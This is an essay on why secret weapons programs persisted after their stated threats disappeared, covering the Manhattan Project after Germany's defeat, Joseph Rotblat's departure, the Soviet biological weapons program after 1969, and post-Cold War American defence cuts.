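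Spending fell from an average of $85 million a month in the eight months up to Strasbourg to $61 million in the next eight. The drop probably had little to do with the news about Germany, since construction had peaked in early 1944 and the factories were starting to operate. Makhijani's institute, IEER, says that work accelerated after the Alsos findings. Total spending can't show whether it did, because Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most and cost little compared with the factories.

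Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, still put it at 120,000 three months after Strasbourg, in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). Employment began to fall quickly only in September 1945, after Japan's surrender, when more than 10,000 people left.

The leaders had also underestimated the project's cost. Roosevelt approved the full-scale project in December 1942 on the basis of a report that itemised $500 million, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. By May 1943 the Military Policy Committee expected to need about $850 million, which was still only about half of what the bomb eventually cost. Because the figures were so uncertain, the committee decided not to tell its superiors yet and to review them around August.

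June 1944 was therefore a better time than November to ask whether to stop. Stimson was already treating the race as over, and more than half the money was still to be spent. Success was also in doubt. The online history *The Manhattan Project* describes problems at every major plant that summer, including a huge uranium plant that might have become a "white elephant" if engineers had failed to make a vital part. An official who wanted the bomb only as an answer to Germany would have had a strong case for cutting back in June, but a weaker one by November because much less remained to be spent.

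### The fear of an inquiry

Congress knew little about what it was paying for, and some members were losing patience. On 25 February 1945, Patterson told Stimson that Representative Engel of the military spending subcommittee was threatening to demand an investigation. Engel and two colleagues had asked many questions about land, housing and roads. Patterson answered that no project was more secret or more important, and that Bush and other highly qualified people backed it. About two weeks earlier, he had told another House subcommittee that the War Department was working on the project at the president's direction and that it was most important to winning the war. He did not mention Germany in his memorandum. He suggested showing Engel a rough cost breakdown and letting four trusted members of Congress visit the main sites.

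Six days later, James Byrnes, the director of the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt in a memorandum that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Byrnes had helped get the project its money, materials and top priority, according to the Nuclear Museum, so he could expect some of the blame. Makhijani, who quotes the memorandum, also quotes Jack Madigan, a War Department official. Madigan predicted that Congress would not investigate a success, but that if the project failed, "they won't investigate anything else".

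These warnings are the best evidence that past spending affected the project. A canceled bomb would have looked much like a failed one, with more than a billion dollars spent and no weapon. But an official who fears an inquiry into failure may also want to stop a doubtful project before it costs more. Byrnes suggested to Roosevelt that scientists from outside the project review it, not that it continue regardless.

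Truman's arrival is a partial test of whether responsibility for past spending kept the project going, because he had none when he became president in April 1945. As a senator he had tried to investigate the project in 1944, and when Stimson refused, he wrote that the War Department would be responsible for any waste. Groves and Stimson briefed him on 25 April for no more than 45 minutes, according to Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Groves noted with relief that Truman showed no concern about the money.

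This suggests that the project did not depend on its founders' need to avoid embarrassment. But by then it had spent 90% of what it would spend before Hiroshima, and Stimson expected a bomb within four months, so Truman could have decided to finish it even if he ignored the money already spent.

The institutional explanation fits the Manhattan Project less well. The project had an enormous workforce and large contractors, but secrecy kept most workers from knowing what they were making, and they had little attachment to their jobs. On average, 20% of the construction workers at the Hanford plutonium site in Washington State left each month, and resignations outnumbered dismissals by three to one. Legislators who might have defended local factories did not know what the factories were for, and those who asked questions were mostly looking for waste. The project's influential supporters were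 few, mainly Groves, the senior scientists and some officials whose reputations depended on its success.

### The war with Japan

Supporters of the decision to continue can point out that the United States was still at war. The April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* described the bomb as a way to win "the present war more quickly" and save American lives. That purpose remained after Germany's defeat, which left Stimson freer to pursue it. *Four Days in May* recounts that on 28 May he decided to make the bomb his "primary occupation". On 18 June, Truman met his advisers to consider a plan to invade Japan, according to Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*.

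The remaining cost was tiny compared with the cost of the war. Wellerstein puts total American war spending at about $300 billion. That is about $220 million a day over the roughly 45 months the country was fighting. The $485 million left to spend after Strasbourg would have paid for a little over two days of war. Even if only half of the daily spending went towards fighting Japan, a bomb that shortened the war by five days would have saved more than that.

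This calculation understates how much the project took from other wartime work, because the project had first claim on scarce materials. It also omits two dangers of continuing: the deaths the bombs would cause and the risk of a nuclear arms race. A good reason to finish the bomb was not necessarily a good reason to drop it on a city, since officials could have chosen a demonstration or a warning instead. But on money alone, the case for finishing was overwhelming for anyone who thought the bomb might work and might hasten Japan's surrender.

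Winning the war was also an early purpose of the project. In March 1942, before Compton's alarm and more than a year before the British report, Bush told Roosevelt that successful use of the bomb "might be determining in the war effort". He added that it would be very serious if the enemy got the bomb first. Bush therefore wanted a weapon that could win the war as well as protection against a German one. The fear of Germany helps explain why Roosevelt gave such a speculative project so high a priority in 1942. It explains much less about why the project continued in 1945, when the aim of winning the war was enough to sustain it.

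That other purpose lasted only until Japan surrendered, but the project spent another $437 million from the beginning of September 1945 to the end of 1946. Fear of an inquiry into a failed bomb can't explain this, because the bomb had worked. A better explanation is that, even before Germany surrendered, Groves and Stimson were planning for rivals that did not yet have a bomb. In the papers from Truman's briefing in April 1945, Groves had written that the country would be much safer if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman that no other nation could catch up for some years, but that the United States could not expect to stay alone indefinitely.

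## Researchers who quit when the threat ended

Groves and Stimson could carry on without a German threat because they also wanted the bomb for the war with Japan and for the years afterwards. Many of their scientists had joined only to stop Hitler from getting it first, but Joseph Rotblat is the only one known to have left Los Alamos because that danger had passed. His biographer thinks that even his case was complicated.

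### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick. By then he had realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he tried to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not make such weapons, but he feared that German physicists would have fewer scruples. After Germany overran Poland, he decided to work on a bomb so that the Allies could threaten to retaliate if Hitler used one, a reason that would no longer apply if Hitler had no bomb.

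He arrived at Los Alamos early in 1944 and soon began to doubt that he was needed. The Americans were still far from finished despite a huge effort, so he thought the Germans could hardly be close. He stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut.

That March, Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his 1985 article, Rotblat recalls Groves saying that "the real purpose in making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets". Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words, but he was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany.

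In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat remembered Groves calling this one purpose of the project. The exact words matter, because one purpose among several would be compatible with a sincere fear of Germany, but if it was the real purpose, that fear was a pretext. Rotblat thought he had told at most one colleague about the remark at the time. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, found it plausible but a little "too perfect". The Men Who Said No, a website about conscientious objectors, quotes Groves as saying that "Russia was our enemy and the project was conducted on that basis". He said this at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, when an American general had good reason to claim that he had always distrusted Moscow.

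Whatever Groves said, Rotblat kept working for about eight more months. He decided to leave only after Chadwick told him in October 1944 that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. The historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed him in 1989, questioned the date because it came before the Alsos mission's discoveries in Strasbourg. But the British had reached the same conclusion by the end of 1943, and Chadwick led the British scientists in America, so he could well have known. If the date is right, Rotblat behaved much as the prudential account recommends, continuing while he could not rule out a German bomb and stopping when he had better evidence that there was none.

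Rotblat's request to leave Los Alamos alarmed the security officers. They had a dossier accusing him of planning to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him to Santa Fe, where he had been meeting a young woman. Rotblat maintained that he was only helping her through a difficult time and that Chadwick had allowed the visits. He could show that some of the dates and places in the dossier were false, and the head of security conceded that it was worthless. Klaus Fuchs, the actual spy among the British scientists, stayed at Los Alamos.

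The head of security still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to the Nuclear Museum, the accusation of spying kept him out of the United States until 1964.

### More than a matter of conscience

The cover story was partly true, since Rotblat had heard nothing from his wife for years. He first made his other reason public four decades later, after an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him to write about it. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) warned readers that he had left out "extraneous personal elements", which might still be important.

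Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks he was pushed out, according to Wellerstein. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves had made an exception to let him join. Then several French scientists who had worked on the project in Canada wanted to visit their old chief in Paris, a Communist, which caused a row between Washington and London. On this account, Chadwick had an interest in calming the row by removing anyone from his team who was not British.

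This is doubtful as a complete explanation because Wellerstein dates the row to December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October or soon afterwards, the row came too late to have prompted him. It may help explain why Chadwick let him go. Rotblat recalled that Chadwick had at first objected, fearing trouble with the Americans.

Chadwick also wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) quotes a letter in which Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" for British physics in Rotblat's return, because he knew more about the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, than anyone then in England. He also knew a great deal about the equipment at Los Alamos and Chicago. After the war, Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's own atomic program. Brown calls Rotblat's exit "far more complicated than the moralistic account"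 he later wrote, "but no less noble".

Rotblat's moral objection may have been sincere, but his case is weak evidence that conviction alone will lead a scientist to quit, because leaving was unusually easy for him. He answered to Chadwick instead of Oppenheimer, had work waiting in Liverpool, and had no American career to lose. He had also heard about Germany from someone with access to secret intelligence. Most of his colleagues had no such source, and Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit the spread of the Alsos findings to keep the scientists working.

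### Why so few followed

Rotblat later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Most often, they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose its further use once peace came. A third group agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

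He compiled this list from conversations he had before he announced his departure and from others much later, because he could not discuss the subject in between. People may therefore have come up with some of these reasons after the war.

Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, joined the bomb project because the Germans might build a bomb. In the 1981 BBC interview *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, he said that when Germany was defeated, it never occurred to him to reconsider: "I simply didn't think, okay?" He called this immoral and explained that people who have decided to do a project keep trying to make it succeed. This differs from the sunk cost effect because he never decided whether to continue.

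Two other physicists gave similar accounts in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's documentary *Day After Trinity*. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's brother, said that nobody slowed down after Germany surrendered. He said the work itself had trapped them, and denied that they kept going because they understood what the bomb would mean for the war with Japan. Robert Wilson, who ran the research division, wished he had walked away but said that leaving "simply was not in the air". According to the film, Los Alamos moved to a six-day week shortly after the Americans learned that the German effort had failed.

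These men were looking back with regret and may have judged themselves too harshly. Thousands of soldiers were still dying in the Pacific, so a scientist who had stopped to think could have decided in good faith to stay. But they all recalled that scientists gave the question little thought, which suggests that some used the war with Japan to justify staying when it wasn't their actual reason.

The people at Los Alamos had already accepted the work, and the physicists with the strongest objections may never have joined. In *Shadow of the Bomb*, a review of Brown's biography, Marnham notes that the leading physicists Max Born and Lise Meitner refused any part in the wartime bomb.

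They also had no example to follow. Wilson, speaking before Rotblat published his article, said in the film that he did not know of anyone who had left when Germany was defeated. Rotblat had worked in Wilson's cyclotron group and had left a few months before the defeat. Wilson may not have known why, because Rotblat had been ordered to keep quiet about his reasons.

### Protest from inside

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He thought complaints carry more weight when the people making them might leave. But the most dissatisfied people often leave first, and then they cannot complain from inside.

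Rotblat had already left when Wilson called a meeting in the cyclotron building on the "impact of the gadget" ("gadget" was the laboratory's name for the bomb). They discussed why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson placed the meeting between January and April 1945 and guessed that 20 people came, though he had earlier said 30 to 50 in the film.

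Robert Oppenheimer had warned Wilson that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers, but Oppenheimer came anyway and dominated it. He pointed out that countries would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and argued that they should know such a weapon was possible before planning the peace. The scientists also feared that the army would keep the bomb secret if nobody had demonstrated it. They agreed to go back and work as hard as they could.

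At a meeting called to discuss whether to stop work on the bomb, Oppenheimer gave a new reason to hurry, which was to test it before the San Francisco conference ended. The conference ended on 26 June, three weeks before the first test, but work on the bomb continued.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had solved most of their main problems and had more time to think. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how they turned to the danger of a postwar arms race. Leo Szilard, one of the first people to conceive of a nuclear chain reaction, tried to see Roosevelt in the spring of 1945, but Roosevelt died before reading Albert Einstein's letter on Szilard's behalf. Szilard instead saw Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, and later recalled that Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". If his memory was accurate, Groves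 was not the only official with the Soviet Union in mind.

A committee of seven, including Szilard and chaired by the physicist James Franck, then wrote the Franck Report, dated 11 June. It advised against an unannounced attack on Japan, on the grounds that the United States would lose public support around the world, start an arms race and make it harder to agree on international control. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place.

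Compton forwarded the report with a covering memo, which Byers thinks he wrote to weaken the report's effect. Four days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". On 1 June, ten days before the date on the report, the committee advising Stimson had already recommended using the bomb as soon as possible.

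Szilard also organised a petition and sent an early version to the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In the covering letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he reminded his colleagues that people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. It carries 70 signatures, including Szilard's, though *Unexpected Opposition*, a short history of the protest, puts the number at 88.

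The petition had to pass through the officials whose plans it opposed. Oppenheimer stopped it from circulating at Los Alamos. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held it until August, when an assistant to Stimson filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. Meanwhile, Groves was looking for something to use against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* describes a letter in which he asked Churchill's science adviser about an earlier meeting.

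Groves also had a poll taken in Chicago. Only 15% of the scientists wanted to use the bomb in the most effective military way, while 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. *Unexpected Opposition* says that someone then manipulated the figures to suggest that 87% favoured some kind of military use, although these two groups add up to 61%.

Neither the Franck Report nor the petition asked the government to stop building bombs. By the summer of 1945 the protesters were arguing about how to use a weapon that already existed or soon would. Only at Wilson's earlier meeting had scientists discussed whether to continue, and they ended up endorsing the project.

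### When leaving changes a program

On 27 March 1945, Patterson asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb, according to Groves's record of the conversation, which Byers quotes. Groves said he had heard no rumours of it and that any such move would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. Rotblat's departure three months earlier had evidently not troubled either man. They agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead.

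His departure could hardly have hurt the project. He had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, which was useful work, but others could do it. Losing the few experts who were learning to compress plutonium with explosives would have done far more damage in the autumn of 1944, when that problem was still unsolved. Even many departures make little difference if the people are easy to replace, like the construction workers who kept leaving Hanford.

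The scientists who protested also had little leverage in threatening to leave. Those in Chicago had time to object because they had finished most of what the project needed from them. The scientists at Los Alamos could still have delayed the bomb, but they were too busy to think about it.

To quit in large numbers, researchers also need to know that others would join them. Suppose 20 essential physicists would each quit if they knew that ten others would. If none of them may discuss it, all 20 stay, and each one concludes that nobody else has doubts. A public resignation could show them that someone does. Resigning publicly is easier for someone leaving an AI company in peacetime than it was for Rotblat, who would have risked revealing the bomb project to Germany and Japan if he had explained his reasons publicly in 1944.

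The Soviet biologist Vladimir Pasechnik had a different kind of influence because he took information with him. He directed a Leningrad institute that secretly worked on biological weapons, and he defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989. The United States had renounced these weapons 20 years earlier, so he was not reacting to news that the threat had ended. He described a Soviet program much larger than Western governments had realised. British and American leaders privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991.

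Moscow could not undo Pasechnik's disclosures to the British by appointing another director. Such disclosures can also be dangerous, because a government that learns of a rival's hidden weapons may build its own. However, Britain and the United States used Pasechnik's information to press for inspections, and neither restarted its biological weapons program.

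## The Soviet biological weapons program after the American renunciation

Most of the program that Pasechnik described to the British did not yet exist when Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969. The Soviet Union had worked on these weapons since 1928, but its leaders approved a huge expansion only at the end of 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet and American governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons.

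Sunk costs don't explain the expansion well, because the Soviet government had hardly begun to pay for it. Prudence explains it better if Soviet leaders believed that Nixon was lying about the American renunciation. But some scientists and officers wanted the program for their own reasons, and it suited them to say that Nixon was lying.

Historians know much less about this decision than about the Manhattan Project. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Russia still keeps the documents secret and the officers who ran the program have spoken only to deny that it existed or was offensive. He relies heavily on his 2012 book with Milton Leitenberg. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of that book by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the two interviewed about a dozen of the program's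 former scientists. These scientists had worked in its civilian part and were not cleared to know what generals and Politburo members said to each other. Much of the story of 1969 to 1971 is therefore hearsay, or inference about what such leaders probably did.

### Ovchinnikov's offer

Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the Soviet program, claimed that in the late 1960s it produced so little that the military command considered closing it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also far behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and until 1964 biologists could not openly teach or practise it.

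The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had Western contacts and knew how far behind his field was. He was also a rising Communist Party member, and in the early 1970s he became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use the new genetic techniques to develop biological weapons. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum, but friends in the Academy of Sciences had told him about its contents. In slides prepared for CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg names three other scientists as co-authors and gives their motive as competition for research money.

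Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas warns that the remark may be apocryphal. But nearly all the scientists interviewed for the book considered him the program's most influential advocate, and several said he had no personal interest in weapons. The current director of his old institute also credits him with persuading the leadership, but calls the work "biosecurity". In 1974 a second decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so Ovchinnikov's field gained much more than weapons laboratories.

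Ovchinnikov made the proposal because he wanted to rescue Soviet biology, but the generals who accepted it had little reason to care about biology for its own sake. They needed a military argument, and Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov gave them one by predicting that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to create new pathogens. If so, the threat had changed, and Nixon could not disprove the prediction by closing laboratories and destroying stocks, because scientists had barely begun to develop the technique.

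### Smirnov's answer to the sceptics

Ovchinnikov's main ally in the military was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a doctor who had run the biological weapons program for most of the time since the war. Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare". Smirnov had to persuade officers who saw no military use for the weapons. Nixon's decision probably made this harder, since similar doubts were part of the reason the Americans had given up their own biological weapons.

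Zilinskas believes Smirnov replied that the Americans had only pretended to stop and had moved the work into universities and private companies. No record of Smirnov saying so is available, and the supporting evidence is thin. In 1970 an American army journal published an article about hypothetical "ethnic weapons", which would harm only people of certain races. Soviet officers may have taken it for official policy, because a Soviet military journal would hardly have printed such an article without approval. Two retired Soviet generals also claimed that the Pentagon had long worked on "genetic weapons", but they published this in 1977, so it is better evidence of what the military said later than of what persuaded it in 1971.

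The claim was useful to Smirnov because nobody could refute it by visiting an American military laboratory. It was not absurd, since a government can easily pay a university to do secret research. The Soviet Union was itself about to hide weapons work in civilian institutes, and people planning to cheat this way may find it easy to believe their rival is doing the same.

Smirnov did not have to persuade many people. General Andrian Danilevich, an authority on Soviet strategy, told American interviewers that Brezhnev disliked military questions so much that he trembled when an exercise required him to decide about nuclear weapons. Brezhnev left such matters to the defence minister. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at the Academy of Sciences, said that the General Staff both defined the threats and chose the weapons to meet them, with almost no political oversight. The published interviews never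 mention biological weapons, but Zilinskas infers that the General Staff had the same freedom with them and that the Politburo approved its proposals.

According to CISSM, however, the defence ministry was "not enthused" and partly kept to its old methods. If so, the program's original supporters were only a few senior scientists, Smirnov's directorate and probably the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet weapons development.

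### Biopreparat

The constituency soon grew. A secret decree of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but reported to the 15th Directorate, a new branch of the General Staff under Smirnov. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, estimated that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons in all. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives his breakdown:

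| Employer | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | About 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers | Research, including genetic engineering, and standby factories |
| Ministry of Defence | About 15,000 | Five military institutes |
| Ministry of Agriculture | About 10,000 | Weapons against crops and livestock |
| Academy of Sciences | Hundreds | Supporting research |

The rest worked for the health ministry and other bodies. These figures come from one defector, Alibek, and Leitenberg rejects some of his other claims, so they are best taken as a rough guide.

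Biopreparat's institutes used genetic engineering to look for more dangerous strains of known diseases. From 1984 their first priority was to make bacteria, such as those that cause plague, resistant to Western antibiotics. The military ran the open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea and had its own research institutes and production plant. According to CISSM, every agent the Soviet Union stockpiled came from the older methods, and the genetically altered ones were ready only by 1990. The expansion therefore offered the prospect of better weapons but added little to the arsenal for most of its existence.

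Biopreparat hid its offensive work behind layers of false explanations, called legends. The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian research, and about 15% of its work was civilian. The "closed legend" was that it studied defences against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance. Many others must have guessed. Domaradskij said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for.

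### Fear or convenience

The scientists interviewed for the 2012 book all remembered KGB officers telling them at briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought the briefings crude. CISSM adds that the officers never offered evidence. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the Convention, but those at Biopreparat say nobody told them. *Pravda* reported that the Convention had come into force in 1975 but left out the two articles that banned the weapons and required their destruction.

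A scientist who heard only these briefings could sincerely have believed that America was cheating. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew better, because they saw the raw reports. He also notes that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals get money. But nobody has produced a document in which a Soviet intelligence chief admits that the American program had ended.

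The United States may even have misled the Soviets on purpose. From about 1965 it fed Moscow false information about its biological weapons, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. After November 1969 the deception included a claim that the United States was keeping a covert offensive program. It ended in mid-1971, after the FBI described it to State Department officials and one of them alerted the National Security Council. The Americans were then negotiating with Moscow over nuclear and biological weapons.

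This weakens the argument that intelligence chiefs must have known the truth, because the Americans had made up some of their raw reports. The 2012 book calls the operation "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists, and suggests it may have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held. There is no sign that the operation determined any Soviet decision. CISSM finds no trace of it in the available Politburo papers or in any account of the 1971 memorandum, and none of the people interviewed had heard of it.

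Soviet leaders tried to check their suspicions in August 1972, when the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four to former American weapons facilities that were being converted into cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. He had a point, because according to Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, the conversion had hardly begun and the building looked much as the Army had left it. But the Soviet leadership had approved the expansion of its own weapons program at least seven months earlier, so nothing Petrovsky saw could have prompted that decision.

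Moscow had also given up a better way to check compliance when it agreed with Washington to drop on-site verification from the Convention. The two governments also removed the British draft's ban on research. The final text bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, so a laboratory can legally grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and outsiders who cannot inspect the laboratory have to guess what the anthrax is for.

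A government that truly feared secret weapons work in American universities should have wanted inspections, even imperfect ones. Soviet leaders disliked foreign inspectors in general, so their opposition to inspections does not by itself prove that they were cheating. But it is hard to reconcile with caution. They expanded their program without better information about American work, when cautious leaders should have accepted some intrusion to get it.

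### Weapons without a clear target

The American renunciation may have made biological weapons more attractive to the Soviet Union, giving it a reason to expand its program. If the United States had really stopped, a secret Soviet program offered an advantage that it could not have had in an open race. CISSM lists this among the possible motives. Zilinskas similarly argues that the General Staff wanted weapons its enemies did not know about and so could not defend against.

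It is much less clear how the Soviet Union would have used that advantage. Zilinskas suggests that it might have infected Americans who survived a nuclear war, so that the Soviet Union would recover first. Many of the scientists assumed the target was China, whose huge population worried Soviet planners after the border fighting of 1969. These were guesses by people without access to the war plans. The known delivery systems were cluster bombs and about 20 medium-range bombers with spray tanks. The Soviet Union never completed a long-range missile to carry its biological weapons to America.

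The Soviet program did a vast amount of research but had few ways to deliver what it produced, so it seems to have served the people and institutions that benefited from it more than any military strategy. Leitenberg raises the possibility that it was a procurement program "run amok". The secret archives may contain a coherent plan, but if that plan depended on attacking the United States, the program's leaders went some 20 years without building the missile it required.

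### From détente to Gorbachev

The program grew throughout the détente of the 1970s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and caused an epidemic, which Soviet officials covered up. When the Carter and Reagan administrations complained about Soviet violations, Moscow accused them of damaging the Convention or détente. Washington had trouble pursuing its complaints because American intelligence on the program in the 1970s was poor. The military closed the Sverdlovsk plant but moved its work to Kazakhstan.

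The evidence is better for the Gorbachev years, thanks to papers from Vitaly Kataev, a senior aide to Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry. They show that by November 1986 the Politburo was discussing how to destroy the biological weapons stockpile and the machinery for filling weapons. Seventeen years of American abstention had not prompted these discussions, but the Politburo was now worried that a planned treaty on chemical weapons would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The defence ministry and Biopreparat still won repeated extensions of the deadline, and advanced research continued, perhaps because the Politburo mainly wanted to remove what inspectors might find.

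After Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments formally protested on 15 May 1990. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission drafted the reply, and Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. By Alibek's account, Karpov told him, "none of what is written here is true". The same month, Zaikov sent Gorbachev a secret three-page memorandum that described the program, with some false details, and claimed that the United States was doing the same. Twenty years after Nixon's decision, officials were still using that claim to defend the program, even to their own leader.

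Gorbachev told Western leaders that he would find out about the biological weapons program, and later that the Soviet Union had no such weapons. He had accepted deep cuts in missiles and tanks over the military's objections, so it is puzzling that he did not stop this program too. Leitenberg's explanation, which he calls apparently the best available, is that Gorbachev was losing power, depended on the KGB for information and faced one crisis after another. The American and British governments were also reluctant to weaken him further by making the dispute public.

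### Yeltsin's order and the closed institutes

Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation after the Soviet Union collapsed, and on 11 April 1992 he ordered the program to end. But he had put General Anatoly Kuntsevich in charge of the commission meant to deal with it. Yeltsin promised to dismiss Kuntsevich and three other senior officials responsible for chemical and biological weapons, but never did. That September, Russia signed a statement with Britain and the United States promising access to its military sites. Western experts visited some civilian facilities, but the defence ministry demanded detailed rules and visits to American military laboratories abroad before it would open its own. The process had broken down by 1996.

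Biopreparat fared much worse than the military institutes, although it had far more employees. After Yeltsin's order, the government cut research budgets and stopped paying thousands of people. Vector lost an estimated 3,500 staff between the late 1980s and 1994, and the bacterial research centre at Obolensk lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Biopreparat's large workforce could not protect it once the state ran out of money. The military institutes had powerful protectors and could keep outsiders away, which seems to have mattered more than the number of jobs.

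Vladimir Putin withdrew Yeltsin's admission after taking office, and Russia now says the Soviet program was purely defensive. The U.S. State Department (2025) maintains that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the program and still has an offensive one. The department's annual compliance report cites expensive renovation in 2024 at the military institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons. The department also says Russia has never mentioned its military sites in the yearly declarations Convention members exchange.

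Secrecy and new buildings are weak evidence of weapons work, since a defensive laboratory might have both. The State Department may have stronger evidence that it keeps classified. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that when the department made similar charges in 2021, the Russian foreign ministry complained of a "lack of any conclusive evidence". Russia could answer much of the charge by opening the sites. The 2012 book acknowledged that nobody outside knew what the three remaining military institutes had been doing since 1992, so "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared". Zilinskas was more worried four years later, partly because Putin had written in 2012 of future weapons based on "genetic" technology and his defence minister had promised to develop the kinds of weapons he listed.

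Moscow accuses the United States of running biological laboratories in Ukraine in breach of the Convention. In September 2026 a deputy foreign minister complained that neither country had answered Russia's questions, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. Ukraine has denied the charge, and the United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about any such violation. The Convention still has no inspectors to settle such disputes. Its members negotiated a verification agreement for six years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

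## American weapons after the Soviet collapse

The Soviet collapse left the Pentagon without its main enemy. President Clinton's first defense secretary, Les Aspin, ordered a reassessment of American defense. In *Report on the Bottom-Up Review*, Aspin (1993) wrote that the threat behind four and a half decades of defense decisions "is gone". By his account, that threat had determined the size of the budget and even the design of the weapons. Its disappearance should therefore have shrunk the budget and ended many of the weapons programs. The budget did shrink, but several of the weapons survived in smaller numbers, and officials gave new reasons for keeping them.

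### How far spending fell

The *Report of the Quadrennial Defense Review* (Cohen, 1997), the next full reassessment, compared American defence with its level in 1985, near the height of the Reagan build-up. The dollar figures below are adjusted for inflation.

| | 1985 | 1997 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence budget | $400 billion | $250 billion | 38% |
| Weapons procurement | $120 billion | $44 billion | 63% |
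| Active-duty troops | 2.2 million | 1.45 million | 34% |
| Defence industry workers | 3.7 million | 2.2 million | 41% |

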